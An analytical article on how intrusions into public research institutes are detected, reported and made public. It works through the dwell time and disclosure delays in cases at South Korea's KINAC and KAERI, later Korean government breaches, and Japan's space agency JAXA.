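# How intrusions into public research institutes are detected and disclosed

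## How an intrusion is found and how it becomes public

A computer intrusion is unauthorised entry into an organisation's network. Public research institutes (the nuclear, space and other science bodies that states fund or own) attract intruders who want documents such as designs, unpublished results and correspondence with ministries. These intruders try to avoid detection and don't disrupt the staff's work, so the first person to notice the intrusion may be in another organisation or another country. The public may hear of it months later, if at all.

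### Four events and the time between them

Newspaper accounts of a breach tend to give a single date, often without making clear which of four events it refers to. Entry is when the intruder first gets into the network. Detection is when someone, inside or outside the institute, first recognises signs of the intrusion. Notification is when an outside party tells the institute that an intruder has got in, or may have. This step does not occur if the institute's own staff discover the intrusion. Disclosure is when the breach becomes known to the public, whether by announcement, leak or forced admission.

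Official documents sometimes use these words differently. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, uses "notification" to mean the victim formally informing customers, regulators and others. Here it means a message from an outsider to the victim.

The two most important intervals are dwell time, which runs from entry to detection, and disclosure delay, which runs from detection to disclosure.

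| Date | What happens | Does the institute know? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Entry: an intruder logs in with a stolen password | No |
| 21 June 2025 | The intruder copies 40 gigabytes of design files out of the network | No |
| 9 September 2025 | Detection: police examining a server that the intruder rented find the institute's network address in its records | No |
| 30 September 2025 | Notification: an officer telephones the institute | Yes |
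| 15 January 2026 | Disclosure: a newspaper reports the breach | Yes |

The dwell time is 190 days and the disclosure delay is 128 days. For the first 21 days of that delay, the police know about the breach and the institute does not. The intruder still has a working password during those three weeks, so the dwell time here is shorter than the intruder's stay. If the institute later announces that it acted on the day it learned of the breach, the statement will be true but will omit the almost seven months between the start of the intrusion and that day.

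Real cases rarely come with all these dates. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a standard format for incident reports. The time of occurrence is marked "if known" and is optional even in the final report, whereas the time of detection is compulsory by then. An organisation can therefore submit its final report without having established when the incident began, which makes it impossible to calculate a dwell time.

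### Who is in a position to notice

The same FSB format lists ways an organisation may discover an incident. The internal ones are a security team, a monitoring tool, an audit, an employee, or staff investigating a different incident. The external ones include public authorities, police, vendors, customers, other firms in the sector, strangers and the attackers themselves.

The institute's computers and network devices keep logs of connections, logins and transfers. A good log entry gives the exact time, the device, the addresses at both ends of the connection, the user and the command, according to *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, a 2024 guide that the Australian Signals Directorate prepared with agencies from the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere. Software compares these entries with normal activity and raises an alert when something differs,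 for example when an account logs in at three in the morning, logs in from two distant cities within an hour, or exports an unusually large amount of data.

Each of these signs can have an innocent cause, as the guide acknowledges. Research institutes probably find it harder than most organizations to tell the difference, since scientists work odd hours, travel, and move large data sets as part of the job. Many intruders also avoid bringing in malicious software and use the administrative tools already on the machines, a practice called living off the land, so that their activity resembles routine maintenance. Nelson and colleagues add that there are usually far too many suspicious events for people to read, so detection depends on how well the filters work. They also point out that signs may become more obvious late in an attack, when the damage may be much larger.

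Some equipment produces few usable records. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), written for the incident-response company Mandiant, describes espionage groups that keep malware on routers and remote-access gateways. These devices have little storage and cannot run ordinary security software, and the malware may exist only in their memory.

A network operator, the company or public body that carries the institute's traffic, can see which outside addresses exchange data with the institute, when, and how much, though encryption normally hides the content. It can also compare traffic across customers. One customer's connection to an unfamiliar server means little, but if several customers connect to the same server in the same week, that is worth a telephone call. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider may for this reason detect malicious activity sooner than any single customer would.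 The operator cannot see what the intruder does from one machine to the next inside the institute.

Police and intelligence services often discover intrusions by investigating the attacker. An intruder needs servers to send commands from and copy files to, and an investigator with access to one of them may find traces of every organisation the intruder reached through it. Evidence from one victim can also lead to others. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre offers part of this work as a free alert service called Early Warning. According to Business Wales' *The NCSC's Early Warning service*, the service draws on public, commercial and closed sources, including some that are not available elsewhere. *New Early Warning service to help defend against cyber attacks* describes alerts ranging from activity that suggests an active compromise to an indication that the organisation is running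 vulnerable software.

The FBI's process for telling victims about an intrusion is the best documented. The 2019 *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process*, by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that the FBI and its partner agencies typically identify victims during their own investigations, and that many victims do not know of the intrusion until the FBI tells them. A coordinating unit receives the information and rates its severity, a manager at headquarters decides whether to notify the victim, and the field office for the victim's area makes contact, preferably in person.

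Secrecy slows the notification of victims. Justice Department guidelines let investigators withhold a notification that would interfere with an ongoing investigation, although under FBI policy, cyber agents should consider notifying the victim even then. Information from other agencies is almost always classified, so agents must first obtain a version they can share, which may contain little detail. Agents told the auditors that a helpful warning includes the affected network addresses, the date or range of dates, and something the victim can look for in its logs. Some victims complained that their warnings lacked some of this information or arrived late.

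The warning may also fail to reach the victim. Blier (2019), in *A Message from the Deputy Inspector General*, said that the FBI's database of intrusions was incomplete and unreliable, so the bureau could not determine whether victims had been notified. This is an old finding about one agency, and the FBI was already replacing the database, but it is a reason not to assume that victims know about an intrusion whenever a government does.

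The maker of a mail server or a remote-access gateway may learn, perhaps from one customer's investigation, that intruders are exploiting a flaw in the product. It can then warn all its customers and issue a patch, a software update that closes the flaw. For most customers, it can say only that anyone running the affected version may have been broken into and should check. Installing the patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside, and Kutscher reports that exploitation now routinely begins before a patch exists. Suppliers of cloud services can be more specific, because the customer's data is on their machines and they hold some of the logs.

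Finally, the attackers may announce themselves. Criminals who want a ransom have to contact the victim, and they often threaten to publish what they took. Verizon's *VERIS Actors* attributes an influx of outside attacks in the incidents the company reviews each year to extortion, because the attackers force victims to act. Outsiders may also find the stolen material. NHS England has a team that watches criminal platforms for data from health organisations, checks what it finds and tells the organisation concerned. In such cases, detection, notification and disclosure can all happen on the same day. Spies who want continued access have no motive to publish, though, so the known cases probably over-represent attackers who announce themselves.

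### Why nobody misses copied data

When an intruder copies the drawings of a prototype, the original file stays in its folder unchanged and opens as usual, so nothing is visibly missing, as it would be if a thief took the prototype itself. Security specialists distinguish between availability, which means that the people entitled to information can use it when they need it, and confidentiality, which means that nobody else can get at it. The FSB classifies exfiltration (copying data out of the victim's network) as a loss of confidentiality. Ransomware, with which criminals encrypt files and demand payment for the key, also attacks availability. Staff notice it because they cannot open their files, a sign that is absent in pure espionage.

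Copying may leave indirect traces, such as a record that an account read the file, a burst of outgoing traffic, or a compressed archive that the intruder forgot to delete. Except for the archive, these traces exist only if a device was recording in the right place at the time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intruders who clone entire virtual disks from the storage system underneath a server. They never log in to the server, so its own security controls do not record the copying. Kutscher describes others who capture data as it crosses a network device, so they do not need to access the computers where it is stored.

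### Finding the intruder and establishing the loss

After an institute detects an intrusion, it still has to work out where the intruder went, which files they opened and what they took. Nelson and colleagues count determining an incident's magnitude among the hardest parts of a response. A superficial search can miss other machines that the intruder controls, and the intrusion then continues there unobserved.

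Even with decent evidence, an institute often cannot list exactly what was taken. Suppose the logs show that the intruder's account opened a folder of 3,000 files, and that 40 gigabytes left the network the same night over an encrypted connection. The institute then knows what the intruder could read and how much data went out. It can reasonably infer that the outgoing data consisted of those files, but it may be unable to confirm this. The format behind VCDB, a public collection of security incidents, allows for this uncertainty. It has a field for the time from compromise to the "first known" exfiltration, separate from the time to discovery, and the field accepts "Unknown" as an answer.

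Logs also disappear. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that default retention periods are often too short, that many systems overwrite old entries when their storage fills up, and that some intruders alter or delete logs to hide their activity. Its main remedy is to send copies to a central store with separate protection. It also advises organisations deciding how long to keep logs to consider that discovering an intrusion can take up to 18 months. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard retention period.

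If the institute in the invented timeline keeps its logs for 90 days, then on 9 September, when the police find its address, the logs reach back to 11 June and still cover the copying on 21 June. By 30 September, when the officer calls, they reach back only to 2 July. The record of the theft expires during the three weeks when the police know of the intrusion but the institute, which holds the logs, does not. The record of the entry in March is gone long before then, so the institute may never learn how the intruder got in.

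The value of a public statement therefore depends on the institute's logs. "We have no evidence that data left the network" is reassuring if the institute has searched complete logs for the whole period. The statement means very little if the logs cover only the last three months of a much longer intrusion, and outsiders usually cannot tell which is the case. In Mandiant's view, an organisation that cannot prove the scope of an intrusion may have to assume the worst case and disclose that. Such an organisation may also simply say that it found nothing.

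### From private knowledge to public knowledge

An institute can tell many other bodies about an intrusion without telling the public. The FSB format has one field for other bodies that the organisation has notified and a separate one for broad communications such as press releases. A research institute might tell its ministry, the police and the national cyber agency within a day and publish nothing for a year. The news then comes out when the institute or the government announces it, when a legislator or auditor forces an admission, or when a journalist, a security company or the attacker discloses it first. Nelson and colleagues treat it as an ordinary possibility that the press will learn of an incident from other sources, and they advise having a media strategy ready.

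Some of the delay is defensible. Responders must choose between removing the intruder quickly and watching for a while to learn what the intruder is after and which other machines are affected. The FBI often asks victims for permission to monitor their systems for this reason, and an announcement would presumably alert the intruder and end the monitoring. But watching is risky, since the intruder may use the time to reach further systems, and an institute that wants to avoid publicity can also use an ongoing investigation as an excuse for delay. Attribution, the judgement about who carried out the intrusion, may come with the disclosure, much later or never. A government may withhold it for diplomatic reasons unrelated to the institute.

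### Five questions for every case

The same five questions can be put to any breach of a research institute, however incomplete the public account.

1. Who saw it first? A discovery by the institute's own staff is evidence that its monitoring worked, at least in the end. If an outsider saw it first, it matters what that outsider was looking at, because another intruder might not have passed through the same place.
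2. How did the institute learn? It may have found the signs itself, received a warning from an agency or supplier, or read about the breach in the press.
3. How long did each stage take? Dwell time and disclosure delay need at least three dates, and public accounts often supply only one or two. The gap between an outsider's detection and the notification is the hardest to recover, since usually only the outsider knows when it began.
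4. Who made it public? A voluntary announcement and a forced admission can contain the same facts, but only the first is evidence that the institute would have spoken unprompted.
5. Could anyone establish what the intruder took? The answer depends on which logs survived and how far back they went, and a statement that nothing important was lost needs checking against both.

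## South Korea's nuclear institutes, 2021

The Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC), a state body that oversees safeguards and security at the country's nuclear sites, has published answers to several of these questions about itself. An intrusion there came to light in January 2021. Five months later, newspapers reported on a breach that a much larger institute, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), had denied. The same centre monitored both institutes, and its working hours mattered in each case.

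### KINAC and the Bulgarian server

At about 8 p.m. on 5 January 2021, after the staff had gone home, a computer at KINAC tried to connect to a server in Bulgaria and download files from it. KINAC reaches the internet through KREONET, a research network run by the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information (KISTI), which is itself a public research institute. A cybersecurity centre at KISTI monitors the traffic, and it emailed KINAC the next morning. Lee (2021) of KINAC recounts in *Experience on Investigating Cyber Incident and Enhancing Cyber Security at KINAC* that the centre described the connection in detail and attributed it to a worm, a malicious program that spreads by copying itself.

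Lee gives the times in the Korean slides for the same talk, *사이버보안 사건으로부터 배운 교훈* (2021) ("Lessons from a cybersecurity incident"). The email arrived at 10:53, almost fifteen hours after the connection. The centre's case number contains the digits 0105221508, which look like a time stamp for 5 January at 22:15:08. If so, the centre had registered the incident by then and took more than twelve hours to tell KINAC.

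The computer belonged to the system that KINAC uses to monitor its servers and network devices. Staff took the computer off the network and searched the firewall's log for its other connections. It had tried to reach a second machine inside KINAC, so staff isolated that machine too. It had also tried to reach the same Bulgarian server six months earlier, so it was infected no later than July 2020.

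Finding the malware took several weeks. KINAC has two internal networks, each with its own monitoring computer, and only one of the networks connects to KREONET. Lee and colleagues assumed that the computer on the other, inner network was clean, compared the programs on the two machines and listed the suspicious ones. They then connected the infected computer to the internet through a mobile phone, away from the institute's network, and waited for a suspicious program to make an outside connection, which happened only occasionally. They found three malicious programs. KINAC's antivirus software had detected none of them, even with its latest updates, and the institute sent its findings to the manufacturer.

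The firewall log had contained evidence of the connections since July. Lee concedes that KINAC had not been paying attention to its security logs, and that it could have detected the connections itself if it had. The infected computer ran Windows 7, which Microsoft no longer supported. KINAC had upgraded its employees' computers but missed this one and several other devices. It also lacked proper equipment for a forensic investigation, although similar incidents had occurred before.

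KISTI's centre made the discovery, but perhaps late. The attempts of July 2020 presumably left KINAC by the same route, but Lee mentions no warning from that time. The centre may not yet have had reason to distrust the Bulgarian address, or it may have missed a brief connection in the traffic of a whole research network. The outside monitor and the institute's own log both covered the event, but neither led to an alarm for six months.

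Lee describes what the malware tried to download but does not discuss whether it sent anything out. KINAC also found employees' computers trying to reach the suspicious addresses, and told their owners to reformat them. Reformatting removes the malware and most traces of what it did, so a later investigation would have had little evidence of what data had left those computers. Nothing in the account clearly indicates espionage. The programs may have been ordinary criminal malware. If so, it is more worrying that they went undetected for so long, because a careful spy would have been harder to detect.

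KINAC now reviews its firewall log every week and, according to the slides, finds two to five suspected infections each time. Lee published this voluntarily. The paper reached nuclear engineers nine months after the email and is franker than any statement in the KAERI affair.

### KAERI, from 14 May to 8 July

KAERI is the country's main institute for reactor and nuclear fuel research. On 14 May 2021 an outsider got into its internal network through a flaw in its VPN, the encrypted gateway staff use to work remotely. Cimpanu (2021) reports in *North Korean hackers breach South Korea's atomic research agency through VPN bug* that the flaw was exploited from thirteen internet addresses.

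KAERI discovered the intrusion on Monday 31 May, seventeen days after it happened. It blocked the attackers' address and upgraded its security, according to Lee's ABC News report, *North Korea attempted to hack South Korea's nuclear think tank, lawmaker says* (2021). KAERI then reported the intrusion to the authorities. The news site Verdict says it did so the same day, but the intelligence service later told lawmakers it was on 1 June.

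KAERI made no announcement. In June the weekly magazine Sisa Journal reported that the government was investigating an intrusion into the institute's research systems, that one analysis attributed the intrusion to a North Korean group, and that KAERI appeared to be hiding the matter. Kim quotes the story in *Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute Admits 'Hacking' Incident*.

Ha Tae-keung, an opposition member of the National Assembly's intelligence committee, also asked about the intrusion. KAERI first told him that there had been no hacking incident, according to Kim's Korea Times report, *North Korea hacked into South Korean nuclear energy institute*. Na writes in *Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute Breached by North Korean Reconnaissance Bureau Hackers* that KAERI and the Ministry of Science and ICT variously claimed that nothing had happened and that they were hearing of it for the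 first time, and handed over documents only when pressed.

On Friday 18 June Ha held a press conference at the National Assembly. KAERI had by then confirmed to Ha that an unidentified outsider had gained partial access through the VPN, and that its records contained the thirteen unauthorised addresses. The day before, IssueMakersLab, a Seoul group of malware analysts, had examined addresses from the attack and traced at least one to Kimsuky, a hacking group that analysts place under North Korea's military intelligence agency. The same address had appeared in attacks on developers of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

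Cimpanu reports that KAERI held its own press conference that day and apologised on its website for the denial, though Kim dates the acknowledgement to 19 June. The institute said it was still investigating who the attackers were and how much damage they had done.

On 8 July the National Intelligence Service briefed the intelligence committee, and Ha passed on the main points to reporters. As 이 reported in *Nuclear research institute hacked by North for 12 days* (2021), the service believed that North Korea was responsible, that KAERI had been exposed for about twelve days, and that no technology data had leaked.

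### Who saw the intruder first

The early reports credit KAERI with detecting the intrusion. The ABC article says the institute noticed unidentified access to its VPN. Security Affairs' *North Korean APT group Kimsuky allegedly hacked South Korea's atomic research agency* says KAERI discovered the breach on 31 May. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of South Korean nuclear research center* (2021), a short entry in a list of state-backed incidents, says KAERI detected it in mid-May. None of them mentions KISTI or explains how KAERI noticed. If an institute learned of a breach by email, a reporter could fairly write that it "discovered" the breach that day.

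Heo Eun-ah, an opposition lawmaker, gave a different account on 1 October 2021, at the National Assembly's annual audit of the science ministry. Heo said that KISTI's centre had seen the attack first and that, when asked why it did not notify KAERI at the time, the centre had replied that it was a Saturday. KAERI heard about the attack the following Monday, according to Kim (2021) in *No Notification Due to 'Weekend' Despite North Korean Hacking*.

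Heo had a political interest in embarrassing the government, but the centre explained the delay without disputing it, and the science minister, Lim Hye-sook, accepted the facts at the hearing. Those responses are better evidence than the early reports, which relied only on KAERI's and Ha's versions. Heo's account also fits what a network operator can see, since the intruder connected from outside addresses, at least one of which had a history of use in hacking. The public record does not show what alerted the centre.

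Nobody gave a date for the Saturday. It could have been any of the three between the intrusion on 14 May and the report to the authorities, and the implications for KAERI differ greatly depending on which it was.

| KISTI's centre sees the attack | KAERI hears | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 15 May | Monday 17 May | KAERI knew within three days of the entry, then waited two weeks to report it |
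| Saturday 22 May | Monday 24 May | KAERI waited about a week to report it |
| Saturday 29 May | Monday 31 May | KAERI blocked the attackers on the day it heard, and reported the breach that day or the next |

The last weekend fits best because, according to press reports, KAERI discovered the breach and responded to it on Monday 31 May. KISTI would then have detected the intrusion on 29 May, fifteen days after the intruder got in, and KAERI would have learned of it when the notice arrived, though this is an inference. The Council on Foreign Relations gives a mid-May date, which would suit the first weekend. However, its entry also says that KAERI removed malicious code from the VPN before it could run, which is hard to reconcile with KAERI's admission that the intruder reached some of its systems.

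The intelligence service's figure of twelve days does not match the seventeen days from 14 May to 31 May. Twelve days counted forward from the entry end on Wednesday, 26 May, and twelve counted back from the discovery begin on 19 May. The service may have counted only the days on which investigators could show that the intruder was active, or the figure may be loose, since 이's article gives both "over 12 days" and "about 12 days". Kim's report of the October audit places the twelve days in April, which is probably a slip, since it contradicts the entry date that KAERI gave.

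### 1,488 notices and no telephone calls

If the weekend was that of 29 May, the intruder's route into KAERI stayed open for about two days after someone had recognised the attack. Heo presented this as the centre's normal practice. When it detected something at a weekend, it waited until the weekend was over to pass the information on. Over the previous three years it had sent 1,488 notices of suspected hacking, all by email or text message, and had made no telephone calls.

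The timing at KINAC in January looks similar. The connection was made on a Tuesday evening, and the email arrived mid-morning on Wednesday. Someone, or some software, was evidently monitoring the network at night, but the warnings seem to have gone out during office hours. Even a prompt email on a Saturday would have been of limited use unless someone at the institute was reading the inbox.

The 1,488 notices come to about 500 a year across all the institutes the centre watches. KINAC alone, once it began reading its own firewall log, found two to five suspected infections a week, or roughly 100 to 260 a year. The two counts may not be comparable, because KINAC's includes any computer that broke the firewall's rules in a suspicious way, and many of those cases may have been trivial. Still, an institute that relies on the centre's emails and does no monitoring of its own cannot assume that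 the centre sees most of what the institute could find for itself.

Lim told the hearing that the method of notification had been a problem, and that the centre would also notify institutes by telephone from September. This was an improvement that took little effort. In Kim's account, Lim did not say whether anyone would be on duty at weekends to make the calls.

### What the intruder took

In June KAERI could not tell the public whether it had lost anything. Ha warned that a leak of nuclear technology could be as serious as the 2016 hacking of the defence ministry's network, but he had no evidence that one had occurred. The intelligence service's assurance in July is the most authoritative statement on whether anything was lost. Ha relayed it to the public, though he had accused the service of covering up North Korean hacking and had no reason to soften its message.

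The assurance is still weak. In one place 이's article describes it as covering "important" data and in another as covering technology data, and neither version clearly includes staff lists, correspondence or passwords. The service gave the assurance while the inquiry was still under way. KAERI's VPN had recorded the thirteen addresses, which provided a usable record of who came through the gateway. The assurance depends on whether the servers behind the gateway recorded which files those visitors opened, and neither KAERI nor the service addressed this in public.

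### Concealment or a staff mistake

Ha accused KAERI of a cover-up. KAERI apologized and said an employee had mistakenly stated that "there was no hacking incident" when the institute suspected an intrusion but had not confirmed any damage.

This reply confuses knowing about a break-in with confirming damage from it. KAERI knew about the break-in before the June inquiries that led to the denials, because it had already blocked the attackers and filed a report with the authorities at the end of May or on 1 June. An individual press officer may not have known this.

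KAERI also gave a second explanation, which is inconsistent with the first. According to Na, it admitted to the National Assembly that it had been unable to speak truthfully because the case was under investigation. By that account, the denial was deliberate. KAERI could reasonably have declined to comment to protect the investigation, but it didn't need to tell a member of the intelligence committee that the incident had not happened.

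To its credit, KAERI reported the breach to the government within about a day of learning of it, assuming it learned on 31 May. What happened in June can fairly be called a cover-up in the sense that KAERI hid the intrusion from the public and, for a time, from the legislature, but the agencies that could act on it already knew. The ministry's part is harder to judge, because an official who claimed to be hearing of the breach for the first time may have been telling the truth.

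The breach was disclosed about eighteen days after KAERI discovered it, or twenty days after a sighting on 29 May. KAERI was not responsible for the short delay. A leak to a magazine started the disclosure process, and a lawmaker who could demand documents completed it. Ha still needed IssueMakersLab to explain what the addresses meant. Kim reports in *North Korean Hacker 'Kim Suki' Launches Comprehensive Cyber Attacks* that Heo also worked with white-hat hackers, who use their skills to improve security, to trace the group behind the attack. Without that help, the documents would have shown little more than that a breach had occurred.

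### Korean practice since 2021

Four years later, the reporting rules for nuclear sites still had the same gaps. *Development of Institutional Basis for Physical and Cyber Security Event Notification Regulation* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by KINAC, cites the KAERI attack as one reason for reform. Korean law requires nuclear operators to report security incidents "without delay", but it lacks detailed rules on deadlines and on which incidents count. The equivalent American rules set limits of fifteen minutes, one hour or four hours, depending on the event. Under the Korean version that Han and colleagues drafted, operators would have four hours to report a cyberattack that could have an adverse effect.

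They also want the law to define when an operator "recognises" an event, since any deadline runs from that moment. At KAERI, a four-hour limit would have expired on the Saturday if it ran from when the monitoring centre saw the attack. If it ran from when the institute read the centre's message, KAERI could have met it on Monday afternoon. All of these duties concern reports to the authorities, and none would have obliged KAERI to tell the public.

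In a later case, the interior ministry acknowledged on 17 October 2025 that someone had gained access to Onnara, the government system on which civil servants exchange documents and memos. The intruders had access from September 2022 to July 2025, according to The Korea Herald's editorial *E-government holes* (2025). They used stolen digital certificates to log in through the government's remote-access gateway. Their many failed logins were recorded but triggered no alert. KINAC had the same failing, but here it affected a far more important system and lasted almost three years.

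The ministry learned of the Onnara intrusion in mid-July 2025 through the National Intelligence Service, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Signs of Onnara System Hacking Detected in July*. It tightened the login procedure on 28 July and 4 August but said nothing publicly. On 8 August the hacker magazine Phrack published the findings of two pseudonymous researchers, Saber and cyb0rg, who had broken into a workstation the intruder was using and copied what they found. Saber told the magazine The Diplomat that the discovery was an accident, in *China Hacked South Korea's Government, But Was It Really North Korea?* (2025).

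Officials then kept quiet for another ten weeks. The president's spokesperson claimed to have no accurate information. The national internet security agency referred The Diplomat to the science ministry, which said it was responsible only for the private sector. When the interior ministry finally commented, it played down the theft of certificates, saying most had expired. It had cancelled the few valid ones on 13 August, five days after the article in Phrack, so publication may have sped up at least that part of the response. The government still did not know who the intruders were or what data had leaked. Most analysts think the intruders were in China, but disagree about which government they were working for.

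The Korea National Diplomatic Academy is a think tank and training school under the foreign ministry. Intruders had access to its online education system from April 2025 to February 2026, when the intelligence service noticed suspicious activity and alerted the ministry. The ministry shut the system down at once but did not tell the public for more than five months. It disclosed the breach in July 2026, only after a news report, according to *Personal data of 10,000 diplomats leaked in suspected cyberattack* (Park, 2026). The system held names, email addresses and other details for about 10,000 accounts, close to a complete list of the ministry's personnel.

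Officials argued that the breach had been hard to detect because the attackers used a flaw unknown even to the software's developer. The flaw explains how they got in better than it explains why they went unnoticed for ten months, since they returned several times and could have been detected on each visit. SC Media's *South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs data breach impacts thousands* (2026) reports that the server stood in the ministry's headquarters and was exempt from regular security checks. KINAC's forgotten Windows 7 computer had been overlooked in a similar way. According to The Record's *Hackers were inside South Korea's diplomat training system for 9 months*, the ministry acknowledged in its notice that it could not yet determine exactly what the intruders had seen or copied.

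The ministry also had a legal deadline, because Korean privacy law gives an organisation 72 hours to report a leak of personal data to the regulator. It filed its report on 19 July, a day before its public notice. Park (2026), in *Nearly 100,000 cyberattacks hit foreign ministry, affiliates in 6 months*, gives both February and April as the date the ministry first knew. Perhaps it learned of the intrusion in February and of the data leak in April. On either date it missed the deadline by months, so a fixed deadline does not guarantee a prompt report.

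The same article reports that the foreign ministry counted 16,254 hacking attempts in the first half of 2026. An expert whom Park interviewed pointed out that the defences had detected and blocked these attempts. The count therefore does not measure intrusions that the ministry's defences failed to detect, like the one at the academy.

In February 2026 the government's AI strategy committee criticised the country's security checks for taking place only once a year or when an agency buys equipment, and for testing paperwork more than defences. The committee's plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026) ("Roadmap for introducing vulnerability reporting, repair and disclosure"), would let outside hackers probe participating bodies' systems and report the flaws they find. Korean law currently prohibits such probing even when it is well intentioned. The committee scheduled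 trials for the second half of 2026, with the intelligence service in charge of those in the public sector. The scheme would help find vulnerabilities, but participating bodies would still need a way to detect intrusions that have already happened.

The most recent case suggests that disclosure can be faster, although detection still depended on another agency. On 9 November 2026 that agency told the interior ministry that hackers had got into the email system officials use for work. The ministry announced the breach on 16 November, as 강 reports in *행정업무용 이메일 해킹…행안부, 관계기관 합동점검 착수* (2026) ("Official email hacked: interior ministry begins joint inspection"). By then it had found abnormal logins to more than 300 accounts, reported the leak to the privacy regulator and informed the people affected. It said the hackers had probably come in through weak local-government networks and then used a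 flaw in the system that lets users sign in once for several services. Disclosure took one week, compared with three months for Onnara and five for the academy, but a single case does not establish a pattern.

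## Japan's space agency and meteorological institute, 2023

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) develops the country's rockets and satellites. Its 2023 breach resembles KAERI's in that an intruder came in through the VPN, another organisation noticed, and the public heard about it from the press. By most accounts, the police alerted JAXA. They do not run its network connection, so they must have learned of the intruder by some means other than monitoring it.

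### From a published flaw to a newspaper story

In June 2023 a network equipment maker disclosed a flaw in one of its products and asked customers to update their software. Intruders apparently used this flaw to enter JAXA's network, according to Jiji Press' *JAXAにサイバー攻撃 不正アクセス、機微情報含まず* (2023) ("Cyberattack on JAXA: unauthorised access, no sensitive information included"). The date of entry is uncertain. Early press accounts put it in the summer, while Jiji Press' *JAXA Hit by Cyberattacks Even after Countermeasures* dates the attack to June. If June is right, JAXA had a few weeks at most to install the update before the intruders got in. Similar supplier warnings recur in the American cases.

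The intruders reached JAXA's central Active Directory server, which manages employee IDs, passwords and viewing privileges, according to The Record's *Japan's space agency hit by cyberattack*. Anyone who controls such a server can impersonate almost any employee.

JAXA received a warning in October. It blocked the malicious connections, disconnected the affected machines and informed the science ministry, but made no public announcement. The Yomiuri newspaper first reported the breach on 29 November. A government spokesman and JAXA confirmed it the same day, between four and nine weeks after the warning. JAXA handled the questions better than KAERI had because it did not deny the breach, but it refused to say when the attack had taken place.

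### "An external organization"

JAXA also refused to say who had warned it. Its spokesperson said the information came from an external organisation, according to Sugiyama (2023), in *Japan space agency hit with cyberattack, rocket and satellite info not accessed*. Japanese newspapers reported that the police had warned JAXA. An article on the news platform Nordot cites sources close to the matter, who said that JAXA did not know of the possible breach until the police contacted it.

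JAXA (2024) kept its earlier wording in *Report on Unauthorized Access at JAXA*, published on 5 July 2024. Kyodo News' *Japan space agency admits info leak in last year's cyberattacks*, which covers the same announcement, states as fact that the police notified JAXA.

The two versions are compatible, since JAXA later in the same document includes the police among the "external organizations" it worked with, alongside the incident-response centre JPCERT and the government's information technology agency. When describing the warning, JAXA's English text switches between "an external organization" and "external organizations". This may be an accident of translation, since Japanese nouns usually have no plural, or there may have been a second warning. The police account is probably right, although it rests on anonymous sources and some outlets may simply have repeated the Yomiuri.

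It is less clear how quickly the police acted. According to Sugiyama's summary of the Japanese coverage, they learned of the attack and told JAXA in the autumn. But AFP's *Japan space agency likely penetrated by cyber attack* (2023), which summarises the Yomiuri's story, reports that the police became aware "earlier this year". The warning may have been prompt if the first account is right, but the second allows for a delay of weeks or months before the police told JAXA.

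### How the police could have known first

Neither JAXA nor the police have publicly explained how the police found the intrusion. The possibilities that follow are inferred from the police's usual methods.

The police may have found JAXA's address on a server the attackers used to send commands. The National Police Agency (2022), in *令和3年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* ("Threats in cyberspace in 2021"), describes analysing malware from known attacks to locate command servers in Japan, then asking the companies that run them to disable the malicious functions. It had 27 servers disabled this way in 2021. The report does not mention checking the servers' records for other victims, but that would be an obvious step where the hosting company cooperates.

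The police may also have discovered the JAXA breach by investigating an attack on another victim. In January 2025 they blamed the JAXA attack on MirrorFace, a hacking group they link to China. MirrorFace had been trying since February 2023 to enter the networks of 37 organisations through VPN flaws, according to The Japan News' *Chinese hacking group has launched over 200 cyberattacks on Japanese gov’t, firms* (2025). If one of the others called the police before October 2023, they could have used the malware and the outside addresses in its logs to look for the same attackers elsewhere. JAXA supplied the same kinds of evidence to outside bodies after its own breach. The police also had a standing arrangement to exchange information about suspected espionage with some 8,200 companies and other bodies that hold advanced technology.

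A foreign government could have passed on a tip. Vumetric's *Japanese Space Agency JAXA hacked in summer cyberattack* (2023) mentions that American and Japanese agencies jointly warned about BlackTech, a different Chinese group, in September 2023. They were therefore cooperating on Chinese hacking a month before JAXA got its warning, which makes a tip plausible but does not confirm it.

The police's own internet sensors are a less likely source. They offer no service, so most of the traffic that reaches them comes from people and programs probing addresses at random. In 2024 each sensor address received about 9,520 suspicious connections a day, according to an extract from the national threat report by the Nagasaki Prefectural Police (2025). Police can use such counts to see which flaws attackers are looking for, but not to tell whether an attacker has got through a particular VPN.

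ABC News' *Japan links hacker MirrorFace to dozens of cyberattacks targeting security, tech data* reports that the police based the 2025 attribution on the group's targets, methods and infrastructure, so by then they knew a good deal about its servers. This doesn't show that they knew it at the time of the warning, because they had fifteen months after that to learn it and JAXA's own evidence to help them.

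The police did at least have an established practice of warning individual victims. After learning in 2021 of attacks by APT40, another group with suspected Chinese state backing, they contacted each targeted company to warn it of possible malware and suggest how to respond. As of March 2022, none of those companies had confirmed a leak. This is an example of a useful early warning, although the police were reporting on their own work.

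### The campaign of 2016 and 2017

Police had investigated earlier attacks on JAXA, in a case that centered on the attackers' servers. In 2016 and 2017, hackers attacked about 200 Japanese companies and research institutes. The National Police Agency dates the attacks on JAXA and others to between June and December 2016. The Record's *Japanese police say Tick APT is linked to Chinese military* reports that the hackers used servers that two Chinese nationals had registered under false identities. The suspects were an engineer living in Japan and a student. Both left the country after police questioned them.

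The public learned of this on 20 April 2021, when the government said police had sent the JAXA case to prosecutors. AP reported that the police blamed Tick, a group they believed took direction from a unit of the Chinese army. Prosecutors dropped the case against the engineer that October and gave no reason.

More than four years passed between the 2016 attacks and the announcement. The police may have warned victims privately much earlier, but no date for any such warning is public. It is also not public who first noticed the attacks. The police presumably got at least part of their list of 200 victims from the rented servers, because they could hardly have assembled it from separate complaints by organisations that were mostly unaware of one another. If so, some victims probably learned of the intrusion from the police.

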